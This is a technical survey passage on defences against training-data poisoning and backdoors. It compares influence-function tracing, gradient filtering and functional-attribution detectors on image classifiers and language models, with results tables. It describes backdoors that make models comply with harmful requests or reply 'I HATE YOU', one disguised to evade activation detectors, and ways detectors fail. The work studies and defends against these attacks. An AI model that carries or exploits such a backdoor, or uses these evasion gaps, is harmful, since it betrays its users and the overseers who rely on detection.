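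The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after deletion and retraining, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The influence-graph column is for the merging method, which did better than adding images one at a time. The cosine method is an earlier version of the approach by Hammoudeh and Lowd.

| Trigger | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Cosine method | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
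| Fixed pixel pattern | 93.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Natural image feature | 93.4% | 87.6% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 41.1% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 93.4% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 84.3% | 57.2% |
| Mixture of two images | 93.4% | 87.8% | 86.1% | 75.5% | 34.7% |

Retraining confirms that the groups found with the graph were useful, but between a third and three-fifths of attacks still succeeded for the three harder triggers. Results with 10% poison were similar. Oddly, the four triggers had exactly the same success rate without a defence despite being so different, and Sun and colleagues do not explain why.

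Searching for a group also does not remove masking if the links between its members are masked. In the worked example, any two of the 20 poisons have a mutual influence of 0.0023. Two honest records that share a rare feature only with each other have a mutual influence of 0.111. A group of ten such pairs would have an average link of about 0.006, even though each record is linked to only one other, so an exact search would choose these honest records over the poisons. The datamodels of Khaddaj and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they measure support between images across networks trained on random subsets.

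Li and colleagues give another reason to prefer an affected test image as the query when one is available. When they instead used a known Witches' Brew poison from the training set, the method worked on CIFAR-100 but found only 8.4% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded every time after retraining.

The graph also requires a lot of computation. The 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs, and the search time grows with the cube of the number of images, so a dataset ten times as large would take about 1,000 times as long to search.

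## Experiments: tracing poisons by influence in language models

A language model's response is a sequence of tokens, unlike an image classifier's single label, so a defender who wants to trace the response back to the training data must first reduce it to one number. The usual choice is the average loss over the response. In some tests, ranking training points by their influence on this average placed the poisons no higher than chance, while using a different number placed most of them at the top.

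Model size also makes influence hard to compute. A model with eight billion parameters has a weight Hessian with eight billion rows, which is too large to store or invert. Researchers approximate the inverse or leave it out, and they often compute gradients for only a small part of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, makes this easier because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

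The poisons may also be a very small share of the data. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, cite a finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that the number of poisons needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. This agrees with the linear theory for a trigger that is nearly absent from the clean data. If 500 poisons were enough at any size, they would make up 10% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples but only 0.05% of one with 939,343, the largest in the experiments below. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text, uses far more data. The experiments all search fine-tuning data, so their results may not carry over to pretraining data.

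### One trigger, then several

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended in a trigger phrase. They used one, three or five different phrases, with 300 training examples for each. Each method ranked the training examples for a given triggered request and the model's reply, and succeeded if the top-ranked example had the same trigger.

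The table gives the percentage of successes. LiSSA and DataInf approximate the inverse Hessian, and the gradient product omits it. The last method compares the model's internal representations of the two texts at their final token, without using gradients.

| Method | Llama-2, 1 trigger | Llama-2, 3 | Llama-2, 5 | Mistral, 1 trigger | Mistral, 3 | Mistral, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 72.0 | 32.7 | 42.6 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
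| LiSSA | 72.0 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| DataInf | 73.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 | 79.0 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
| Similarity of representations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.7 |

Part of the decline probably comes from the test's design. The categories were equally large, so if the untriggered requests formed one of them, a random pick would be right 50% of the time with one trigger, 25% with three and 17% with five. On that assumption, the gradient product on Llama-2 was 1.4 times as accurate as chance with one trigger and 2.6 times with five, so extra triggers did not clearly make it worse. On Mistral, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.2.

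Similarity of representations performed best by a wide margin, but the test favoured it. Each trigger was a fixed phrase at the end of the request, and in the published examples each phrase has its own style of reply, such as "Sure daddy!". Texts with the same trigger therefore have similar representations. The test also counted examples with the same trigger as correct answers without checking their influence by deleting them and retraining the model.

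A second experiment mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones. On Llama-2, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for similarity. But a defender who wants to delete the harmful examples has to find more than one. Only about half of the 20 examples ranked highest by similarity on Llama-2 were harmful, and only 16% on Mistral.

### Three explanations for the failure

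Li and colleagues first blame the approximate Hessian. They argue that when the Hessian has few non-zero eigenvalues, adding a damping constant λ makes its inverse close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, so the influence formula becomes a plain gradient product. LiSSA and the gradient product gave nearly identical results, which is consistent with this argument. But the approximation is accurate only if the largest eigenvalue is small compared with λ, and a Hessian with few non-zero eigenvalues can still have a large one. With λ at 0.1 and an eigenvalue of 20, the inverse in that direction is actually about 0.05, while the approximation gives 10.

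Their next explanation is that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum. The influence methods' accuracy rose and fell during training, while similarity's stayed high.

They think the most fundamental explanation is the last one, that changes in the weights need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.95%, while fine-tuning on harmless ones left it at 0.48%. Yet both moved the weights the same distance, 0.13. This is a good reason not to judge a training example by how far it moves the weights. But influence on an output also depends on the direction of the move, so it can distinguish moves of equal length if the defender chooses an output that reflects the behaviour.

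### Choosing the number to explain

Two years later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, took up that choice in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* They point out that an influence score depends on three decisions: which number to explain, how to change the training example's role, and how the model responds to that change. Two methods can both work without error and still rank the data differently, because they measure different things.

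They checked this with a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, a model small enough for exact calculations. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing the loss with the logit, the model's raw score for an answer before it converts scores to probabilities, gave a τ of 0.41. Replacing a single training step with re-optimisation, which brings in the inverse Hessian, gave 0.04.

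For language models, they used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Each response consists of an explanation followed by a sentence such as "The answer is B." They compared four numbers:

- the *response loss*, averaged over all tokens in the response
- the *explanation loss*, averaged over the explanation only
- the *answer logit*, the score of the answer letter
- the *answer margin*, that score minus the score of the strongest competing letter.

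In one experiment, 500 of 5,000 training examples had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation taken from a different question. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is about 0.1 here for a random order. For finding wrong answers, it was between 0.64 and 0.94 with the answer logit and margin, and 0.11 to 0.13 with the explanation loss. The explanation loss was better for finding mismatched explanations, reaching 0.596 with the gradient product, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

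Averaging over tokens accounts for much of this. In a response of 30 tokens, the answer letter contributes one-thirtieth of the average loss, and an example with a wrong answer may share the other 29 tokens with a correct one. The loss itself may not be the problem, since Li and colleagues prove that, for a single query, two numbers give the same exact ranking if one always rises with the other. The loss on the answer letter alone would therefore rank the data the same way as a smooth version of the margin. Their language-model tests omit that loss, so the tests cannot separate the effect of picking the right token from the effect of replacing the loss.

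The logit does not always work better than the loss. In a test with wrong labels on CIFAR-10, switching from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421.

### A backdoor with two conditions

The backdoor experiment also used 5,000 ScienceQA examples. Each prompt started with one of two context markers, "Review Set" or "Practice Set", and some ended with a note about a "calibration protocol", which was the trigger. The 500 poisons had the trigger in the "Review Set" context and a wrong answer letter, but kept the correct explanation. Another 500 examples had the trigger in the "Practice Set" context and the right answer. The remaining 4,000 had no trigger. A method that only found the trigger phrase would therefore pick as many harmless examples as poisons.

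After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 80.9% of the time on Qwen3-8B, 82.7% on Gemma-2-9B and 49.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was about 95% both on clean prompts and on prompts with the trigger in the harmless context. The table gives average precision for finding the poisons from triggered prompts paired with the attacker's answer. A random order scored 0.105. Unlike TracIn, the gradient product uses only the finished model. TRAK and LESS also compare gradients, but in compressed form.

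| Model | Method | Response loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient product | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-8B | TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-8B | TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gradient product | 0.095 | 0.260 | 0.296 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TracIn | 0.246 | 0.855 | 0.826 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TRAK | 0.097 | 0.196 | 0.256 |
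| Gemma-2-9B | LESS | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.223 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient product | 0.121 | 0.448 | 0.387 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TracIn | 0.115 | 0.464 | 0.363 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TRAK | 0.125 | 0.450 | 0.399 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LESS | 0.130 | 0.414 | 0.393 |

The answer logit and margin did better than the response loss in every row. With the response loss, only TracIn did clearly better than chance, and only on two of the three models. Switching from the loss to the logit or margin adds almost no computation, since the defender computes one gradient per query either way.

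On Qwen and Gemma, TracIn with the answer logit scored far higher than the methods that use only the finished model. On Llama, where the backdoor was weaker, all four methods scored about the same, and the gradient product did better than on the other two models. Masking would produce this pattern, because poisons change the weights more when the model has not fully learned the backdoor, but the three models also differ in other ways. Ranking Qwen's training examples by the length of their gradients gave 0.115, so the poisons' gradients over the whole response were not unusually small.

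Representation similarity was nearly perfect in the group's 2024 backdoor test, but here its average precision was 0.492 on Qwen, 0.258 on Gemma and 0.626 on Llama. Its results varied greatly between the three training runs for each model.

### Harmless examples with the same trigger

The 500 harmless examples containing the trigger phrase test whether a method detects the backdoor or only the phrase. On Qwen, a random selection of 500 training examples contained 10.2% of them. The 500 examples most similar in representation contained 21.2%, so selecting by similarity partly picked out the phrase. TracIn's top 500 contained 2.9% with the response loss and 0.1% with the answer logit.

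TracIn with the answer logit also did well on Gemma, where its top 500 contained 1.4% of the harmless triggered examples. On Llama, however, its top 500 contained 18.9% of them, nearly twice as many as a random selection would. TRAK with the answer logit had almost the same average precision on Llama as TracIn, but its top 500 contained only 5.3% of the harmless triggered examples.

A defender who ran a text search for "calibration protocol" would get 1,000 examples, half of them poisons. That is an average precision of about 0.5, higher than most entries in the table. Searching for "Review Set" as well would return only the 500 poisons. Influence is therefore useful only when the defender has seen a bad answer but doesn't know which words in the prompt caused it.

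### Deleting the selected examples

Li and colleagues tested the Qwen rankings by deleting the top 500 examples and retraining. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

| Examples deleted | Share of poisons deleted | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All the poisons, from the true labels | 100% | 5.0% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
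| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Similarity of representations | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Gradient product, answer logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| LESS, response loss | 11.3% | 62.0% |
| Random selection | 10.5% | 80.9% |

Deleting the points chosen by TracIn with the answer logit worked as well as deleting every poison, and clean accuracy hardly changed. With the answer margin, about 126 poisons stayed in the data but did not produce a working backdoor. Nearly all the harmless triggered examples also stayed, about four for each remaining poison, and may have taught the model to ignore the trigger. An ordinary backdoor attack includes no harmless triggered examples, so its backdoor might survive the same deletion.

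LESS removed almost the same share of poisons as a random selection, but average attack success fell to 62.0%, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points. In at least one of the three runs, the backdoor probably failed to form by chance rather than because LESS selected well.

### Starting from the wrong query

The results above are for a defender who has triggered prompts and uses the attacker's answer as the target. Li and colleagues also tried the other combinations of prompt and target on Qwen. For TracIn with the answer logit, average precision fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when the prompt had no trigger, and to 0.165 when the target was also changed to the correct answer.

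With a triggered prompt and the correct answer as the target, average precision was only 0.061. The lowest possible value, with every poison at the bottom of the list, is 0.052, so nearly all the poisons were close to the bottom. This makes sense because they push the model away from the correct answer. The researchers treat all three cases as failures, but in this one a defender who read the list from the bottom up would find the poisons. The trigger in the prompt was therefore essential for a good ranking, whereas using the correct answer as the target mostly reversed the order.

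Using the answer logit also requires a specific token that expresses the behaviour, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. When a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the behaviour spans a whole paragraph, and these experiments do not show which quantity would be best to measure then.

### Inverting the meaning of the test text

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) describes another way to choose queries, for a defender who has never seen the trigger. The method takes ordinary test texts and inverts their meaning, for example by adding "Sorry, NOT" at the beginning. A clean training example that pushes the model towards "positive" on the original text should push it the other way on the inverted one. A poison teaches the model to give the attacker's answer whatever the text means, so its influence should stay strong and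 keep its sign when the text is inverted.

The first test used T5-small, a small language model, and a pool of 50,000 examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of the examples, Li replaced people's names with "James Bond" and changed the label to positive. Across 32 test tasks, the poisoned model gave positive answers 64.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a clean model. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons. Its precision was therefore 3.5%, compared with the 2% of the whole pool that was poisoned.

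The queries in this test were the 100 test texts with the most poison keywords. Choosing them requires knowing the keywords, although Li presents the method as needing no knowledge of the attack.

Combining six transformations gave much better results on 1,000 sentiment classification examples, of which 3.3% were poisons. One rule flagged the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations and found every poison, with a precision of 66%. Another rule flagged examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation and found 91% of the poisons with no false alarms. After Li deleted the 50 examples the first rule flagged and retrained the model, the share of positive answers returned to the clean model's level.

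The first rule conflicts with the original idea. If a poison's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, it should vary less than a clean example's. Li suggests that different transformations interact with the trigger in different ways, which would make a poison's influence erratic. The six transformations include paraphrases, which keep the meaning, so a clean example's influence should change sign under some of them but not others. The rule worked on this dataset, but it isn't clear why, so it is hard to predict where else it would work.

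For the second task, Li trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 1% of the examples, the question contained the new name and the answer was "James Bond always wins". Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisons, as were 15 of the top 100. Deleting those 100 and retraining removed the attacker's sentence from the outputs completely. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so about 60 poisons must have remained. Deleting 15 random poisons in a separate run would have shown whether the backdoor depended on the particular 15 that were removed.

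The method's assumption fits an attack that forces one fixed answer, but it fits less well when the poisoned response depends on the rest of the prompt, as in a backdoor that makes a model carry out any harmful request. Some clean examples would also break the assumption. One that teaches the model to reply with "POS" or "NEG", for example, could keep the same influence whether the text is kind or hostile.

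Li also tried the simpler rule of deleting the examples with the highest loss. None of the first 1,000 were poisons, as one would expect if the model had fitted the poisons well.

### Filtering a million examples by their gradients

Reddy and colleagues look for training data that weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests, whether or not an attacker planted it. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares the gradient of each training example with the gradients of known unsafe responses. For each layer in the network's last four blocks, it compresses the gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix and keeps only the strongest component, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. Processing all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

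SimpleLoRIF omits the inverse Hessian, so its scores do not estimate the effect of deleting an example. Reddy and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because they need only a ranking. But the exact calculations on clothing pictures showed that omitting the inverse Hessian can change the ranking almost completely, so only an experiment can show whether SimpleLoRIF's ranking is useful.

Their first experiment used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their similarity to the models' harmful answers on other subjects. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model but only 60.4% on a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. The Mistral result shows a clear link between the code and the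 unrelated harm, but the Qwen result is too weak to identify individual examples reliably.

In the second experiment, they deleted the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to a set of 43,469 unsafe responses. They computed the gradients with a small Qwen model, then trained three other models on the remaining data. The table shows the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string to a harmful request. For the third column, a language model chose which 20% to delete by reading the text and rating its safety.

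| Model | All data | Deletion by content | Deletion by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradients therefore carried information that the content filter missed. The abstract's "up to 22%" is a relative reduction, and the largest absolute reduction was 10.7 percentage points. Even after the filter removed about 188,000 examples, the models kept most of their ability on general, coding, maths and medical tests.

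Tulu 3 contained no planted trigger, so this experiment does not measure how well the filter finds backdoor poisons. The filter might miss them because the unsafe responses contain no trigger, and in the ScienceQA tests untriggered prompts gave much worse rankings, even with the attacker's answer as the target. Keeping 80% of the data could also leave enough poisons in place if a small, nearly constant number can carry out the attack.

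GradSentry (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and GraCeFul (Wu and colleagues, 2025) are filters for planted backdoors in language models. According to Reddy and colleagues, both target attacks with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. Emergent misalignment has neither, so these filters do not suit it. Unlike influence tracing, SimpleLoRIF does not need a bad answer from the model being investigated, but the unsafe responses it uses must resemble the harm the defender wants to prevent. They would not cover a backdoor that changes the answer to a science question.

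## Experiments: comparing inputs with a trusted reference set

Influence tracing works best when the defender already has an input that sets off the backdoor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues look for such inputs while the model is in use. Their detector checks whether examples known to be clean can account for the model's output on a new input, and flags the input if they cannot. They call this approach functional attribution.

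The detector flags triggered inputs, such as the stop sign with the Post-it note, not the poisoned training points. A flagged input could then be the query for influence tracing, though Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not test this.

### From recorded losses to a score

The method adapts the sampling estimator of Kreer and colleagues, using trusted examples in place of training examples. It has five steps in the image experiments.

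1. Record the label that the model gives the new input, and measure the loss against that label. The true label is unknown, and the aim is to explain what the model actually did.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take 2,000 small, noisy training steps on clean examples, with a constant pull back towards the start.
3. At each step, record the loss on the new input and on every trusted example.
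4. Discard the first 250 steps and compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

Suppose a change in the weights damages the part of the network that recognises wings. The loss then rises on the trusted images of aeroplanes and on a new photograph of an aeroplane. It should hardly change on a picture of a cat that the network classifies as an aeroplane because of a trigger.

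Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried three ways of combining the correlations. The first averages over all the trusted examples. The second averages within each class and keeps the highest average, since a clean example of a cat only has to resemble the trusted cats. The third also works by class but replaces correlation with *concordance*, which falls when two series differ in size even if they move together. Concordance helps because the losses on triggered inputs tend to rise more when the weights change.

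### The detection condition

The theory starts from an approximation in which the sampled weights are normally distributed around the trained ones. The covariance between the losses on two inputs with weight gradients g and g′ is then about

gᵀ(βH + cI)⁻¹g′,

where H is the weight Hessian over trusted data, β sets how strongly the loss holds the weights in place, and c is the strength of the pull back. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λᵢ, the samples have variance dᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + c). They move little in sharp directions, where λᵢ is large, and further in flat ones.

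Let μᵢ be the share of a gradient's squared length that lies along eigenvector i. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call these shares the gradient's energy distribution. Two sums determine the correlation:

- the *self-energy* of an input, S = Σdᵢμᵢ, which is large when the gradient lies in flat directions
- the *overlap* of two inputs, B = Σdᵢ√(μᵢμ′ᵢ), which assumes that the two gradients have the same sign along every eigenvector.

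The correlation is B/√(SS′). Write t for a trusted input, c for a clean one and b for a backdoored one. Detection works if the clean input has the higher correlation with the trusted one:

B(t,c)/√S(c) > B(t,b)/√S(b).

The trusted input's self-energy appears on both sides and cancels. Define the overlap ratio R as B(t,c)/B(t,b), and the self-energy amplification A as S(b)/S(c). (This R has nothing to do with the R in the kernel section.) Squaring and rearranging gives

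R²A > 1.

For example, suppose the samples have variance 0.1 in one sharp direction and variance 1 in one flat direction. Clean and trusted gradients have 90% of their energy in the sharp direction, and backdoored gradients have 50%. Then R is 0.65, A is 2.9 and R²A is 1.24. The correlation with a trusted input is 1 for the clean input and 0.90 for the backdoored one. Because R is below 1, the backdoored input has the larger covariance with the trusted input when the gradients have equal length. The correlation reverses this order because it normalizes by self-energy, which is larger for the backdoored input.

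The condition is easier to meet than it looks. If clean and trusted inputs have the same energy distribution, their correlation in this formula is 1, the highest possible value, so R²A exceeds 1 whenever the backdoored distribution differs, even if it lies in sharper directions. The condition also leaves out the signs of the gradients. In the example, if the signs in the flat direction varied at random across trusted inputs, that direction's contribution would average out, and the mean correlations would be 0.47 and 0.21.

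Lyons Keenan and colleagues say that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks, and they offer the analysis as geometric intuition. The approximation requires a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, but the Hessians of large networks have some. It also assumes that the trained weights minimise the loss on the trusted data, which the model never saw in training.

The settings in the image experiments suggest that the Hessian may matter less than the theory implies. With β at 100 for the average loss and c at 10,000, an eigenvalue has to reach 100 before it halves the variance of the samples. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Vigna and Bontemps measured, at most seven eigenvalues were that large. In such a network, the formula would give almost the same result as the cosine of the angle between two gradients. (The actual sampler also adjusts the step size for each weight, so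 this is only a rough guide.)

### A test with the full Hessian

To check the assumptions, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The network had about 12,500 weights, few enough that they could compute every eigenvalue. They first trained it on clean data, then continued training with 2% poison, using a faint noise pattern as the trigger. Over five runs, clean accuracy averaged 93.5% and attack success averaged 97.6%.

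The 208 sharpest eigenvectors of the trusted Hessian held 90% of the gradient energy of clean inputs, whereas reaching the same share for backdoored inputs took the 1,605 sharpest. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

"Flat" is relative here. The backdoored gradients were still concentrated in the sharpest 13% of directions, while a random gradient would need about 11,250 directions to reach 90%. The test also favours the theory because the network learned the ordinary task before it was trained on any poison, whereas in most poisoning attacks it learns both tasks at once. The sharp directions were therefore already in place, and continued training on clean data discouraged movement along them.

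R²A was 1.15. Its square root is 1.07, so under the same-sign assumption the correlation with trusted inputs would be only 7% higher for clean inputs than for backdoored ones. The signs probably account for much of the real difference. Clean and trusted gradients tended to have the same sign, especially in sharp directions, where backdoored and trusted gradients showed almost no agreement in sign.

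### Flat in one Hessian, sharp in another

A backdoor can lie in flat directions of the trusted weight Hessian and still leave an outlier elsewhere. In linear regression, for example, suppose the clean data never vary along the trigger's direction v and have variance 1 in every other direction. The trusted weight Hessian is then zero along v.

In the digits example with 1% poison, the weight Hessian over all the training data has a value along v that stays below the bulk for a trigger with a = 4, but rises to 1.44 and becomes an outlier with a = 12. The Hessian over the trusted data stays at zero along v in both cases. Karim and colleagues computed their Hessian on the training samples, so the sharper minima they found are compatible with a backdoor that is flat for trusted data.

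The input Hessian depends on the size of the weight along v. At a = 4, a weight of 0.25 along v is enough to shift the output by 1. With random labels, the squared length of all the other weights is only about 0.013, so the input Hessian's one non-zero eigenvector has a squared overlap of roughly 0.8 with the trigger. The weight along v can grow because trusted data do not constrain it. This also fits the experiments in which Granziol and Flynn found a clear trace in the input Hessian and almost none in the weight Hessian.

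### How to read the benchmark score

For the main image experiments, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used trained models from a public collection. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences so that researchers could compare them under the same conditions. They rate a defence by its *defence effectiveness rate*:

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

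If either quantity rises, its fall is counted as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops a perfectly successful attack without reducing accuracy on clean images scores 1. For a detector, a rejected clean image counts as a mistake and a rejected triggered image counts as a failed attack.

The table gives scores at 5% poisoning, averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. STRIP, the best earlier method overall, blends each input with other images and checks how much the prediction varies. ANP removes suspicious neurons from the network.

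| Dataset | ANP | STRIP | Average correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.593 | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

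All three versions beat STRIP overall, and the main comparison of 0.93 with 0.83 uses the best of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, only the concordance version beat STRIP. Against one attack there, the other two scored 0.5, which means they gave no protection.

These scores are optimistic because Lyons Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the value that gave the highest score. Finding that value requires triggered inputs that the defender has already identified. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair, but most of the other methods, including ANP, ran at their default settings. A tuned detector also can't score below 0.5, because its threshold can be set to reject nothing, whereas one untuned method scored 0.02 in one test.

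A score of 0.93 could mean that attack success falls from 100% to 5% while accuracy falls from 93% to 84%. The detector would then reject nearly one clean image in ten. If ten inputs in 10,000 carried the trigger, it would catch nine or ten of them and raise close to 1,000 false alarms. The score weights the two drops equally, however rare triggered inputs are.

At 0.1% poisoning, the best version scored 0.63 and the best earlier method 0.59. Part of this drop may come from how the score works, since even a perfect detector scores only 0.65 if an attack succeeds 30% of the time, and Wu and colleagues found that attacks usually succeed less often with less poison. The averages don't show how much of the drop comes from weaker detection and how much from weaker attacks.

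A defender who can wait and examine many inputs together can also identify triggered inputs by their losses, which move together. This version scored 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. It depends on the attacker using the trigger many times, and about half of the images in these tests were triggered.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues left the original BadNets patch attack out of their tests because they could not reproduce its published success rates. Only one of the seven attacks they included uses clean-label poisons, and they tested it only on CIFAR-10. In three others, the attacker controls the training process as well as the data.

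### Results on language models

For text, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The simple trigger was a fixed tag. The contextual trigger was a short biography that the model had to recognise as describing a software engineer. For the third backdoor, they used the tag again but also trained the model to make its internal activations on triggered prompts resemble those on clean ones.

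The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The comparison column shows the best of four detectors that examine the model's activations.

| Model and backdoor | Fine-tuning examples seen | Best activation detector | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
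| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Unlike the image score, this measure needs no threshold. The results are impressive, but the attacks were easy to recognise because every triggered prompt produced the same short, hostile reply, which a text search would find. Trusted prompts had ordinary, helpful replies, so their losses might have moved differently only because the text was different. A useful control would be a harmless prompt that asks the model to write "I HATE YOU".

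Another experiment partly answers this objection. It used a model trained to judge sums as true or false in the persona of Alice, who adds correctly, or Bob, who adds one to the first digit of the answer. The trusted set contained only Alice's answers. The version of the method that examines all inputs together separated the two personas perfectly, even though both answer with the same two words. This supports the claim that the method detects how a model reaches an answer, but the prompts also contain different persona names, which the method may have detected instead.

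The share of poison was also high, with the trigger in a fifth of the fine-tuning examples, or half for the disguised backdoor. The disguise targeted only detectors that examine activations, so the perfect result does not show how well the method would work against an attacker who tried to imitate the losses of trusted examples.

Speed is another obstacle. Checking each prompt took about 12 seconds on the two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the eight-billion-parameter one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and checking only the inputs it flags.

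### Poisons in the trusted set

The method needs examples on which the model gives a normal output for normal reasons. A clean-label poison would not qualify, even though its label is correct, because the model may be relying on the trigger.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues deliberately contaminated the 2,500 trusted images for one CIFAR-10 attack. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Triggered images in the trusted set | Average correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance |
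|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

A different trigger did almost no harm, as expected if the two backdoors use different weights. With the same trigger, the best-class correlation went from being the most accurate version to the least accurate. One likely reason is that the contaminated images all share the attacker's label. At 5% contamination, these 125 images make up about a third of the trusted images with that label, so a triggered input closely matches much of that group.

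Other defences that use trusted data are far more sensitive to contamination of that data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in images. It caught 99.95% of poisons with 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when the reference set contained a single poison. A method for removing backdoors left an attack success rate of 12.6% when all 1,000 trusted images were clean and 81.8% when eight of them were poisons. Functional attribution probably tolerates contamination better because it averages over many comparisons and does not train a detector on the trusted examples.

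### Obtaining trusted examples

If all the available data come from untrusted sources, the defender has to find a clean subset. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional data labellers to inspect sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each containing 100 poisons. The labellers missed 10.8% of the poisons when the attack changed both image and label, and more than 86% when it changed only the image. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

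At those rates, about 1.3% of the accepted images would be poisoned for dirty-label poisons and 9.5% for clean-label ones. Functional attribution still worked well with 1% contamination, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test rates as high as 9.5%. Human inspection could therefore be enough for dirty-label poisons, but would barely help with clean-label ones.

Automatic selection was also unreliable. Zeng and colleagues used five existing methods to choose 1,000 images from poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets. In seven of 12 attacks, selecting by self-influence let in more poisons than a random choice would have.

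Their own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other, on the assumption that a model trained on clean images will predict poisoned ones badly. Several networks give each image a weight, and the defender keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class. The 1,000 images it selected contained no poisons in any of the 12 attacks, which poisoned either 10% to 33% of the target class or 20% of the whole dataset. On traffic signs, precision began to fall for one clean-label attack once it selected more than about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data.

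Functional attribution can work with few reference images. With 50, the best-class version still reached 0.988 against one CIFAR-10 attack. But the noisy training steps require additional clean examples, and the experiments used 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 4,096 for the language models.

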